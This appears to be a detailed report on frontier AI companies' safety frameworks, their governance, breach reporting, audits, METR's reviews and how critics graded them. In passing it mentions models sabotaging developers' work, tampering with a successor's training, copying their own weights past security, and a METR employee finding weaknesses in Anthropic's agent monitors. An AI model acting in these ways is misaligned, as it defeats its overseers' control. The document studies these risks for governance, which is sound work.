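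Neither state law sets the level of danger at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and neither requires a company to promise to pause. California can also punish a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment to "appropriate security" is easier to defend than a promise to finish every test within three months.

Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May and explained that its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Keeping the documents separate lets a company set more ambitious voluntary targets without risking a penalty for each one it misses, but readers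 can't assume that a promise in the better-known document is legally binding. California's ban on misleading statements probably also covers what the companies say about their voluntary policies, but they can still change those policies.

SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Even if the promise had been part of the framework that the law requires, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons, which it did anyway.

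## Who made the decisions, and what could outsiders see?

Even under firmly worded rules, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. In 2023 and 2024, the people making these judgements worked for companies that wanted to sell the model, so it matters who else saw the evidence and who could overrule the decision.

### One decision, three companies

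Suppose that a new model's biology results are close to a threshold and the product team wants to release it next month.

Under RSP 2023, Anthropic had to send the results promptly to its board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults about changes to the policy. A member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer had to make sure the company kept its commitments. The officer reported to the board and the Trust every quarter, noting any deficiencies, and had to report substantial failures sooner. But Anthropic didn't specify in its procedural commitments who would decide whether to release the model.

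RSP 2024 specifies who makes these decisions at Anthropic. Staff write a Capability Report in which they describe the tests, argue that the model is far enough below the threshold and recommend what to do. Other internal teams comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide. If they choose to release the model, they must first send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Trust. If the model needs stronger safeguards, a separate Safeguards Report goes through the same process, and the company must reapprove those safeguards at least once a year.

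The directors therefore have a chance to object, but the policy gives them no vote on the release and no minimum time to read the report. It also has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Outside experts have even less influence. Anthropic planned to use their comments mainly to improve its future methods, and said only that it would "likely" ask for them before deciding a high-stakes case.

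OpenAI illustrated its procedure with the example of a newly trained model that scores High for persuasion. The Preparedness team includes the score in its monthly report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. The group's chair accepts the evidence, the team proposes safeguards, and the group agrees to them. The chair then sends the plan to the leaders, who approve it. The board receives all the documents and doesn't intervene. Our biology model would go through the same steps.

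OpenAI's advisory group had little independence. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive had chosen, appointed the group's members and chair after consulting the board. The membership was to rotate every year. The chair made the group's final decisions, even if most members disagreed. Leadership could also make decisions without the group, so that the group couldn't "filibuster".

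It's reasonable to stop advisers from blocking an urgent decision by taking too long. But OpenAI already had a fast-track procedure for emergencies, and it didn't limit the filibuster clause to them. The leaders could have used the clause to halt a dangerous model at once, or to release a model before the group had finished its review.

OpenAI's board had the strongest formal power in any of the first frameworks. It could reverse a decision (Reuters, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, 2023) or order a different course, and staff had to send it documents without being asked. In an announcement quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said the advisory group would send its reports to the leaders and the board at the same time, making it harder for the leaders to hold back bad news. However, the leaders could make the monthly reports less frequent.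 It was also uncertain whether directors would dare to use their power. A month earlier, the board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

In May 2024 OpenAI gave part of this job to a smaller group of directors, the Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), the committee oversees major releases and has the authority to delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The committee kept its oversight role in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, under which the advisory group recommends safeguards and company leaders accept or reject them.

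Google DeepMind's FSF 1.0 doesn't say who would approve a response plan or stop a release, only what "we" would do. Its acknowledgements name eight people who developed the framework and seven who led the work. Google DeepMind may still have assigned these decisions internally. In February 2025, Google's *Responsible AI* reported that the company had made the framework part of its safety and governance processes for models such as Gemini 2.0.

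Google DeepMind first named its decision-makers in version 2.0, published the same month. Response plans would go to bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company carried out the framework. Outsiders could now see which councils might be involved, but not which would handle a particular model.

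Google DeepMind has since removed the names. Version 3.1's governance section is one paragraph long and refers to clearly defined responsibilities without defining them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an assessment by a member of GovAI, criticized the framework because readers still can't tell who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Some of the missing information is in a separate document, Google (2026), which says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that an AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

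### Who could change the rules?

A company can also clear a model for release by changing a threshold the model would otherwise have crossed, so who can amend the framework matters as much as who approves releases.

| | RSP 2023 | Preparedness Framework (beta) | FSF 1.0 | RSP 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on a release | Not specified | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive chooses | Not specified | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
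| Has a stated power to reverse that decision | Nobody | Board | Nobody | Nobody |
| Proposes changes to the text | Not specified | Any team | Not specified | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approves changes to the text | Board, after consulting the Trust | Leaders, but the board can overrule them | Not specified | Board, after consulting the Trust |

Anthropic's board had more control over the company's safety policy than over individual model releases. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could object to a policy change but could not veto it. At OpenAI, company leaders controlled both the safety policy and model releases unless OpenAI's board intervened.

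Anthropic's system protected better against a convenient last-minute change, because the directors had to approve the change before it took effect. Under OpenAI's system, a change went through if the board did nothing. However, OpenAI gave ordinary staff a larger role, and their proposals had to include the evidence against a change as well as for it.

In FSF 1.0, Google DeepMind promised only to review the framework "periodically". Since version 3.0, the company has had to review the framework at least once a year and check its own compliance. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then examine the result, but again the framework doesn't name them.

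### Reporting a breach

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test or misdescribed a result. In RSP 2023, Anthropic promised a policy for reporting breaches that would allow anonymous feedback, but only "as part of reaching ASL-3". The timing was odd because the rules on testing already applied at ASL-2, and all four shortfalls that Anthropic later admitted came before it had activated any ASL-3 safeguards.

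RSP 2024 removed the delay. Staff could report a possible breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic had to investigate, correct confirmed breaches and protect reporting staff from retaliation. The officer had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk, but could leave less serious cases for a quarterly summary.

One weakness is that the officer also helps make the decisions people might complain about. Anthropic dealt with this by requiring a way to send complaints about the officer to one or more directors. It made no similar provision for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the same decisions. Those complaints would go to the officer, who might have approved the decision too.

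The policy also limits non-disparagement agreements, in which someone promises not to criticise a company. Anthropic said it wouldn't use them in a way that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Anyone offered such an agreement could still raise those concerns and reveal that the agreement existed. Being able to reveal it is important because a secret agreement can make a former employee's silence look like approval.

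Neither OpenAI's beta framework nor FSF 1.0 has a procedure for reporting breaches or a rule on non-disparagement, though staff may have had other channels for reporting. OpenAI planned to let its staff see the reports and decisions made under its framework, with some redactions. This would have helped them notice a breach, but not report one safely. In RSP 2024, Anthropic similarly promised to give summaries of its reports to most staff and nearly complete versions to a smaller group.

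### What the companies promised to publish

In RSP 2023, Anthropic promised to publish its test results "where possible" after it released a model. It could put them in the model card, the document that accompanies a new model, or delay them if that served "a broad safety interest". Such exceptions make sense because a detailed account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic alone decided what was possible, and outsiders would get the results too late to use them to argue against the release.

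OpenAI didn't promise to publish its scorecards. The beta framework says only that the company will maintain one and keep the board and its staff informed. In practice OpenAI went further and published system cards for GPT-4o in August 2024 and o1 in December 2024. In FSF 1.0, Google DeepMind didn't promise to publish test results.

Anthropic made the most detailed promises about disclosure in RSP 2024. When it released a model, it would publish summaries of its Capability and Safeguards Reports with the sensitive parts removed. Where possible, it would also describe which results would show that a model was too dangerous for ASL-2 safeguards. Readers could then compare a model's results with a standard the company had set in advance. Anthropic also promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible breaches of the policy.

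These promises mostly depended on a public release. If Anthropic kept a model for its own use or gave it to only a few customers, it expected to share the test details with the US government instead. The public might then know nothing about a model that staff were using every day. Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in 2026, partly close this gap because they must cover some internal models.

### Audits and governments

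OpenAI's promise of independent scorecard audits was the clearest early commitment to an outside check. The auditors would either repeat the tests or examine how OpenAI had carried them out. Repeating a test gives much stronger evidence, because a sound method doesn't prove that staff followed it correctly. The advisory group would decide how often audits took place, and the leaders or the board could ask for more. But the group's choices were recommendations that went through the usual procedure, so the leaders whose decisions depended on the scorecard had the final say on its audits unless the board overruled them.

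RSP 2023 mentioned external audits only in its non-binding sketch of ASL-4. In 2024 Anthropic promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year. The reviewer would check whether the company had followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. If staff wrote a Capability Report on time, collected comments and sent everything to the board, but misread a crucial test, Anthropic could release a dangerous model and still pass the review.

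A procedural review is still useful because it can catch the kind of shortfall Anthropic found in its own first year. It's also easier to carry out, since a reviewer can use records and interviews to check whether a report reached the board, while checking whether the report was correct requires deep technical knowledge and access to the model.

Google DeepMind was "exploring" whether to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached a warning threshold in testing. In some cases it might also tell them what safeguards it planned and, later, how well they had worked. It didn't say which bodies it meant, and it put off the question of how independent third parties might take part.

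The companies' promises to governments differed in a similar way. In RSP 2024, Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind only "aimed" to share information with governments, and only if a model had reached a Critical Capability Level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Version 3.1 keeps nearly the same wording. Under this rule, Google DeepMind would have no reason to tell anyone if it believed its safeguards were working. Under Anthropic's rule, officials would find out while the company was still adding protection, when they might have time to act.

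### Which checks took place?

Outsiders tested some of OpenAI's models while the beta framework was in force. OpenAI signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and the institute and its British counterpart then tested the capabilities of o1-preview and o1. OpenAI also worked with METR and with Apollo Research, another organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Its February 2025 progress report lists these tests but doesn't mention a scorecard audit, although OpenAI had promised one in the beta framework 14 months earlier. Testing a model's capabilities doesn't necessarily show whether the company reported its own results accurately.

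METR's review of OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss, models whose weights OpenAI had published, was closer to the promised audits. METR lists the review under October 2025, six months after OpenAI replaced the beta framework. The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots.

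It is harder to tell whether Anthropic kept its promises to conduct a yearly review and notify the government. The condition for notifying the government was met by May 2025, when the company activated ASL-3 safeguards, and the first review would have been due around October 2025. But Anthropic hadn't promised to publish the review or announce the notice, so it could have done both without the public knowing.

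METR has published its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first two, from October 2025 and March 2026, examined what Anthropic wrote about the risk that its models might sabotage its work. The third, published in May (METR, 2026), covered the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little catastrophic risk through automated AI research. METR released an updated version alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

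Reviewers in this position can see things that the public can't. For its May review, METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where this private evidence had affected its conclusions. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

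The terms of access could still be restrictive. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. OpenAI gave METR valuable access, including the model's unedited written reasoning, but readers could not know whether OpenAI would have approved a more damaging post.

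METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, handled this problem better. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. Readers of such a statement learn whether the missing information would have changed the result, even though they can't see it.

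### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers traditionally received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late. A misaligned model might do serious damage inside a company long before customers saw it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model can't examine those. Apollo Research pointed out that the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version couldn't have caught them. Apollo Research had an interest in this argument because it planned to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the example is strong.

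Anthropic adopted the idea in the autumn of 2026. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

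*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require the removal of certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Gyges (2026) rejected the bank comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the METR team arrived. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, wasn't truly independent, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

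METR's lack of authority is the most serious concern. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their findings, and the government backs their orders. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but it can publish its findings, and a company that ended METR's access after a critical report would draw attention to the report. That gives METR some influence as long as the public and governments care about its findings. Its social ties are a conflict of interest, although few people outside the AI industry have the expertise for this work. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. This removes a financial conflict but not the social ones.

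## What did METR find the frameworks had in common, and does its summary hold?

METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024, three months after FSF 1.0 appeared. Sixteen companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, and most of them still had to write theirs. METR presented the three existing frameworks as examples of what the signatories had promised.

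METR picked eight themes, wrote a short introduction to each, and quoted the passages it thought relevant from RSP 2023, OpenAI's beta framework and FSF 1.0. The themes were the threats each company covered, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting, elicitation, the timing of tests, accountability, and updating the policy. METR didn't score or rank the companies. Readers can check most of its general statements against the quotations underneath them.

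METR had a stake in the frameworks it was describing because it had helped to bring them about. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it advised Anthropic on RSP 2023, and Google DeepMind thanked it in FSF 1.0. METR later wrote that it had introduced the concept of such policies in 2023.

### Checking the summary against the texts

METR wrote that all three frameworks require tests after a significant increase in effective compute, and also "at regular intervals". The claim about compute is mostly accurate, although Google DeepMind was only "aiming" to keep to its schedule. The claim about intervals is true only of Anthropic, which promised a round of tests every three months. Google DeepMind aimed at something similar, and OpenAI named no calendar interval.

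METR explained that regular tests are meant to catch improvements in a finished model from fine-tuning or better elicitation. OpenAI promised, for the same reason, to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change. But that rule only has an effect if someone suspects a change, whereas with a fixed date staff have to test even when they expect to find nothing.

METR's summary holds less well for halting. METR described the passages under this heading as "commitments to stop deploying and, if necessary, halt development". Anthropic's promise to pause fits that description, and so do OpenAI's limits on release and development. Google DeepMind's passage is a weaker fit because it made a hold optional.

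In METR's defence, Google DeepMind meant both the hold and its alternative, extra tests, to keep models from crossing a threshold without appropriate safeguards. If the tests showed that a model was about to cross a threshold before its security was finished, a hold might be the only option left. But the company could also have judged its existing protection good enough.

Google DeepMind's commitment to halt in the worst case came from the Seoul text, not its own framework. The Seoul signatories agreed that "in the extreme" they wouldn't develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. METR quoted this in its introduction.

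*DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the week before the summit, questioned whether FSF 1.0 deserved to be called a responsible scaling policy, since "it doesn't contain commitments". METR, by contrast, called all three frameworks "detailed public commitments". The post goes slightly too far, because Google DeepMind did write that it "will define" early warning tests and "will publish" substantive revisions. But these are small promises, and METR's phrase is generous for a text that Google DeepMind itself called exploratory.

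METR was more cautious about accountability, describing what it had found as "exploratory intentions". That description is accurate for Google DeepMind, which was still exploring whether to alert outside bodies to its test results. It is too weak for OpenAI, which had written that independent third parties would audit its scorecard.

It also understates Anthropic's commitments. RSP 2023 provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, regular reports to the board and publication of test results where possible. But the only passage METR quoted from it under this heading was a sentence from the non-binding sketch of ASL-4, which said that external audits should support Anthropic's safety measures. A reader who had only METR's excerpts would conclude that Anthropic had promised no accountability. METR may have left out the officer and the reports because its introduction dealt with external oversight.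 However, that introduction also listed publishing test results as a form of oversight, so METR should have included Anthropic's promise to publish them where possible.

The list of threats has a similar problem. In its summary, METR attributed four to each framework: biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. But it quoted all three companies only on biological weapons and replication. On cyberattacks and AI research, it quoted Google DeepMind and OpenAI but not Anthropic, which had no separate cyber threshold and mentioned AI research only in its sketch of ASL-4. The list omits persuasion, which only OpenAI tracked.

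Sorting passages by theme also separated some that belonged together. METR split OpenAI's autonomy scale, putting Low and Medium under replication and High and Critical under AI research. OpenAI's clause about a model that can survive and copy itself is part of the Critical grade, so the replication section lacked OpenAI's most relevant sentence on the subject. METR moved the clause in its next edition.

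METR described a scale on which the protection of model weights increases with a model's capabilities. Only Anthropic had tied such a scale to its models. OpenAI had a trigger but no detailed standard, and the passage METR quoted from Google DeepMind refers only to measures that "may be applied".

METR signaled that some themes were firmer than others. It used "commitments" for halting and "requirements" for timing, but only "outlines" for safeguards and "intentions" for elicitation. But it applied each label to all three companies, and the two strongest labels are on themes where Google DeepMind had promised noticeably less than Anthropic.

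### Shared promises and shared topics

One way to tell whether the frameworks share a commitment or only a topic is to check whether the same action would violate all three. A company would violate all three if it released a model that can coach a novice through making a known pathogen and added no safeguards. It would violate only Anthropic's if it let four months pass without testing a model that had barely changed. It would also violate Anthropic's, but not necessarily the others, if it kept training after a warning while its security was unfinished and staff were writing a more precise test.

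The table applies this test to METR's eight themes.

| Theme | What all three promised | What they had in common only as a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | A threshold that covers help with biological weapons | Replication, at very different levels; AI research, which Anthropic had only sketched |
| Weight security | Stronger security by the time a model becomes dangerous | How strong it must be, and against whom |
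| Deployment safeguards | Added protection before releasing a dangerous model | The standard that protection must meet |
| Halting | Nothing beyond the two promises above | A duty to stop, which Google DeepMind left optional |
| Elicitation | An effort not to underestimate models | A stated method, which Google DeepMind lacked |
| Timing | Tests as effective compute grows, though Google DeepMind only aimed at this | Tests at fixed dates |
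| Accountability | Nothing specific | Audits, publication and internal oversight |
| Updating | Revision as knowledge improves | Who approves a change, and whether the public sees it first |

METR's summary therefore works well as a list of subjects a framework should cover, but less well as an account of what the companies had agreed to do. METR's role in the frameworks' history may have made it more generous about testing and halting. But its mistake on accountability made Anthropic, which it had advised, look worse than it was, so favouritism alone doesn't explain the errors. The format is a likelier cause, because a short introduction to three different passages tends to describe the strongest one.

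### What changed when Anthropic rewrote its policy

METR updated the document in November 2024, a month after RSP 2024 took effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind hadn't replaced their frameworks, so most of the changes concerned Anthropic.

The biggest change was under accountability. Anthropic's single sentence about ASL-4 was replaced by ten numbered commitments, including anonymous reporting of breaches, notice to the US government and a yearly outside review. METR kept the label "exploratory intentions", which now fitted Anthropic even less well. METR also added an entry for Anthropic under AI research, because Anthropic now had a threshold for it.

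The new excerpt on replication is odd. In it, METR quoted Anthropic's explanation of why it had replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint. Yet METR's new conclusion listed replication among the threats that all three frameworks described and the companies tested for. That is defensible, since a checkpoint still leads to further testing, but Anthropic's commitment on replication had weakened.

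The same thing happened in the section on halting. In August, METR had quoted Anthropic's promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In November, METR replaced that quotation with the passage on interim measures but left its introduction to the section unchanged. Readers would have had to compare the two editions to notice that the promise was gone.

METR's new conclusion was also stronger. In August it had written that the frameworks "establish conditions for halting". Now it wrote that they "commit to halting" development, deployment or both if safeguards can't meet "predefined standards". FSF 1.0, which was still in force, had no such standards.

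### From three companies to twelve

By March 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR checked whether the nine newcomers had the same elements. It split halting deployment and halting development into separate elements, for a total of nine elements, and added a table showing which companies had each one. METR updated the table in December 2025.

The overall totals are slightly misleading. METR drew its list from the first three frameworks, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were almost certain to have everything on it. The last column therefore counts only the companies that came later.

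| Element | All twelve, March 2025 | All twelve, December 2025 | Nine newcomers, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Weight security | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Halting deployment | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Halting development | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Elicitation | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Updating | 12 | 12 | 9 |

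Every newcomer had deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a plan to update its policy. Fewer than half addressed elicitation, and only five had conditions for halting development. Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 were the only newcomers with all nine elements. METR's conclusion that "nearly every" policy had capability thresholds overstates the result, because a quarter of them didn't.

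A company needs little to be counted in METR's table. METR counted the chipmaker Nvidia under halting development because of a sentence mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Elon Musk's company xAI qualified under halting deployment with two numerical limits, both easy to check. Its models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which is not a demanding limit.

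Google DeepMind's entries under halting show how much a count of this kind can hide. METR listed the company in every edition, but the passage it quoted kept changing:

- In 2024, the company "would" put a model on hold or add further protocols.
- In March 2025, under version 2.0, its response plan "may involve" a hold.
- In December 2025, under version 3.0, the passage doesn't mention a hold. It gives examples of when the company will consider a risk acceptable and go ahead, for instance because its security matches that of similar models.

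A company that goes ahead only when a risk is acceptable must presumably stop when it isn't, so METR had some reason to keep Google DeepMind on the list. But the table can't show that Google DeepMind's option to stop had gone from explicit to implied.

OpenAI's entry for halting deployment changed in a similar way. METR first quoted the rule that only models at Medium or below could be released. In December 2025 it instead quoted a passage on how advisers can recommend better safeguards and company leaders make the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI still had a rule against releasing High models before it had sufficiently reduced the risks, but METR quoted that rule under capability thresholds.

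METR also kept its claim about regular testing. In March 2025 it dropped the sentence about "all three frameworks", but then wrote in its conclusion that companies would test "at regular intervals". In the December edition, the passages it quotes on timing give a calendar interval for only three of the twelve companies. Anthropic and Microsoft use six months, and the South Korean internet company Naver has a goal of testing every quarter, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Google DeepMind had used very similar figures to Naver's in FSF 1.0 but had dropped them by then.

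In December METR also compared the policies with the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. The elements least common among the newcomers were elicitation and halting development. For both, METR quoted the European code but found nothing to quote from the Californian law. It cautioned that a gap between a company's policy and the law doesn't necessarily mean the company is breaking the law, since it may keep separate compliance documents.

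METR described the December edition of *Common Elements* as "descriptive, not prescriptive", and it states in its index of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that listing a document isn't an endorsement. But METR has also used *Common Elements* as a secondary source, after the European code, for its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample text for an imaginary developer. METR warned that the sample doesn't necessarily represent its ideal framework.

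The December edition covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so it still counts Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause two months later.

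## How did other reviewers rate the frameworks, and why did they differ?

METR described the frameworks without grading them. Reviewers who did grade them usually ranked Anthropic first but gave it a low mark. They disagreed more about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly because some judged only what the companies had written and others also judged what the companies did.

### Were the danger levels set too high?

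When Zach Stein-Perlman first reviewed OpenAI's beta framework in December 2023, he called its publication good news for AI safety. He liked that OpenAI had decided in advance how to respond to dangerous test results and had given its board the power to overrule the company's leaders. The next day he withdrew most of this praise because he now thought the thresholds for High and Critical were far too high. He feared that a system might be able to kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category.

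SaferAI's *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which SaferAI sent to OpenAI for feedback in early 2024, made a similar complaint. SaferAI thought it unacceptable to train a model that could help an undergraduate make a bioweapon while security remained at its existing level. OpenAI required stronger security at High, but hadn't said how strong. SaferAI suggested that only state-sponsored attackers should be able to steal a Medium model, and that not even a state spending billions should be able to steal a High one. Since RAND found that nobody could yet provide such protection, this standard would have stopped OpenAI from training High models.

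In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI's Critical thresholds were too high, but he was less harsh than Stein-Perlman. He appreciated that OpenAI had written them down, whereas Anthropic still hadn't defined ASL-4. This is a fair defence, because OpenAI drew some of its criticism by setting specific thresholds that reviewers could judge.

Stein-Perlman ran into a related problem when he reviewed FSF 1.0 in May 2024. He thought six of its seven Critical Capability Levels described abilities that would be a very big deal. But he wouldn't call the levels too high, because that depends on what Google DeepMind does when a model reaches them, and it hadn't decided. He found the testing plans reasonable but gave the company little credit for the document, which he considered too imprecise for anyone to commit to. He had heard that Google DeepMind's safety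 staff had better and more detailed plans, and he hoped the company would publish them.

Mowshowitz shared this view and called FSF 1.0 "weak and unambitious", though far better than no framework. He thought testing only at every 6x increase in effective compute relied too heavily on abilities growing smoothly. He also worried that Google DeepMind had listed misaligned AI as an extra risk to deal with later, as if models would be aligned unless something specific went wrong. He believed misalignment was more likely and that alignment would take special effort.

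Mowshowitz made two mistakes in comparing the frameworks. He wrote that all three left out unknown dangers, although OpenAI had assigned staff to look for them. He also wrote that Google DeepMind had firmly promised to halt, though its framework made a halt optional.

He was also surprised that FSF 1.0 didn't cover persuasion, since Google DeepMind already tested its models for it. A commenter replied that AI research, autonomy and hacking were much more likely than persuasion to enable extreme harm in the next few years, and guessed that the company's safety team thought the same.

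Another early review, *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework praise and recommendations*, considered how the documents might affect policymakers. Its author thought Anthropic's corporate style gave the impression that everything was under control, while OpenAI wrote more clearly and conveyed more concern. A reviewer who prioritized the effect on policymakers could prefer OpenAI's text even if Anthropic's rules were stricter.

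### Standards from older industries

Safety specialists in industries such as nuclear power estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. Two early reviews recommended that AI companies do the same. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, by Titus, assessed RSP 2023 and OpenAI's beta framework against nine criteria, including covering a wide range of dangers, defining thresholds clearly and publishing most test results. Titus gave no grades, but concluded that both frameworks did more good than harm despite being too vague and not cautious enough, and that neither company had stated how much risk it would accept.

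SaferAI sketched how OpenAI might estimate its risk. In one scenario, an employee leaks a High model and a terrorist uses it to kill 1% of the population. For the whole world, that is about 80 million people. Suppose that the chance of a leak is between 0.1% and 1%, and that the chance of a leak leading to such an attack is also between 0.1% and 1%. The expected number of deaths is then between

80,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 80

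and

80,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 8,000

Two tenfold uncertainties combine into a hundredfold one. This is too rough for fine decisions, but a company could still compare the estimate with a stated limit, and critics could see which assumption to dispute. SaferAI expected the estimates to improve with practice, as it said they had in the nuclear industry. That may take longer for AI, because there have been no comparable AI disasters to learn from. The Federation of American Scientists also saw a danger in too much precision, since companies might mechanically follow requirements that soon became outdated instead of using their judgement.

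In the same review, Titus found a weakness in OpenAI's rule for stopping development. One sign of Critical autonomy was that a model could get its own weights past OpenAI's security, and by then other safeguards might be useless. Titus therefore thought a company shouldn't train or keep a model that came close to the threshold. OpenAI's forecasts only partly solved this problem because they might be wrong.

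SaferAI worried that when a model fails a safety test, developers might go back to an earlier point in the training run, change the data and try again until it passes. Doing this repeatedly will tend to select models that are good at passing the tests, which may not be the safest ones. Developers might end up with a model just below the threshold in every category, which SaferAI thought could be more dangerous than one that had crossed a single threshold.

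SaferAI also listed ways in which OpenAI had improved on Anthropic's policy, including its safety drills, its forecasts and the board's power to reverse decisions. It particularly welcomed OpenAI's plan to test at every doubling of effective compute. It suggested that Anthropic's 4x interval might be too long, citing research in which an important ability, learning from examples in a prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. But SaferAI didn't weigh OpenAI's more frequent testing against its lack of a stated safety buffer, which Stein-Perlman had noticed.

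### A rubric for grading frameworks

In September 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI proposed a common method for evaluating the frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They noted that reviewers had already used British government guidance as a standard. Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had compared Anthropic's policy with the seven practices recommended in the government's guidance on responsible capability scaling. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had checked statements that companies made before the 2023 AI Safety Summit against 42 recommended practices. Such comparisons can show whether a company follows official advice, but not whether the advice is good enough.

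The rubric has seven criteria, which Alaga and colleagues divided into 21 indicators:

- **Credibility:** would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?
- **Robustness:** does it allow for mistakes and surprises?
- **Feasibility:** how hard are the commitments to meet?
- **Compliance:** how likely is the company to keep them?
- **Empowerment:** do the responsible staff have enough resources and independence?
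- **Transparency:** can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them?
- **External scrutiny:** do third parties review the framework and how the company carries it out?

Reviewers grade each criterion from A to F. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. An F means that almost every part needs work. The standard for credibility doesn't depend on what other companies do. Alaga and colleagues acknowledged that an ideal framework might forbid training frontier models until someone could formally verify that they were safe, and all the existing frameworks would fall far short of that.

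"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to use its rubric. The simplest is to survey independent experts, ideally more than 20. A Delphi study adds a workshop, where the experts discuss their anonymous first answers and can then change them. This may improve their reasoning, but it may also lead them to follow the most prominent person in the room. In an audit, reviewers see confidential documents and interview staff. This is the best way to judge criteria such as compliance and empowerment, but it takes more time and needs the company's cooperation.

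Alaga and colleagues gave sample grades to five imaginary frameworks but didn't grade the real ones. The table below illustrates how two of their criteria might apply to the first frameworks. The grades in it aren't anybody's published ratings.

| Text | Robustness | External scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 2023 | C: a 6x buffer, but little evidence that the tests would provide it | E: outside audits appear only in the sketch of ASL-4 |
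| Preparedness Framework (beta) | D: safety drills and a search for unknown dangers, but no stated buffer | C: independent audits of test results, but no outside review of the framework |
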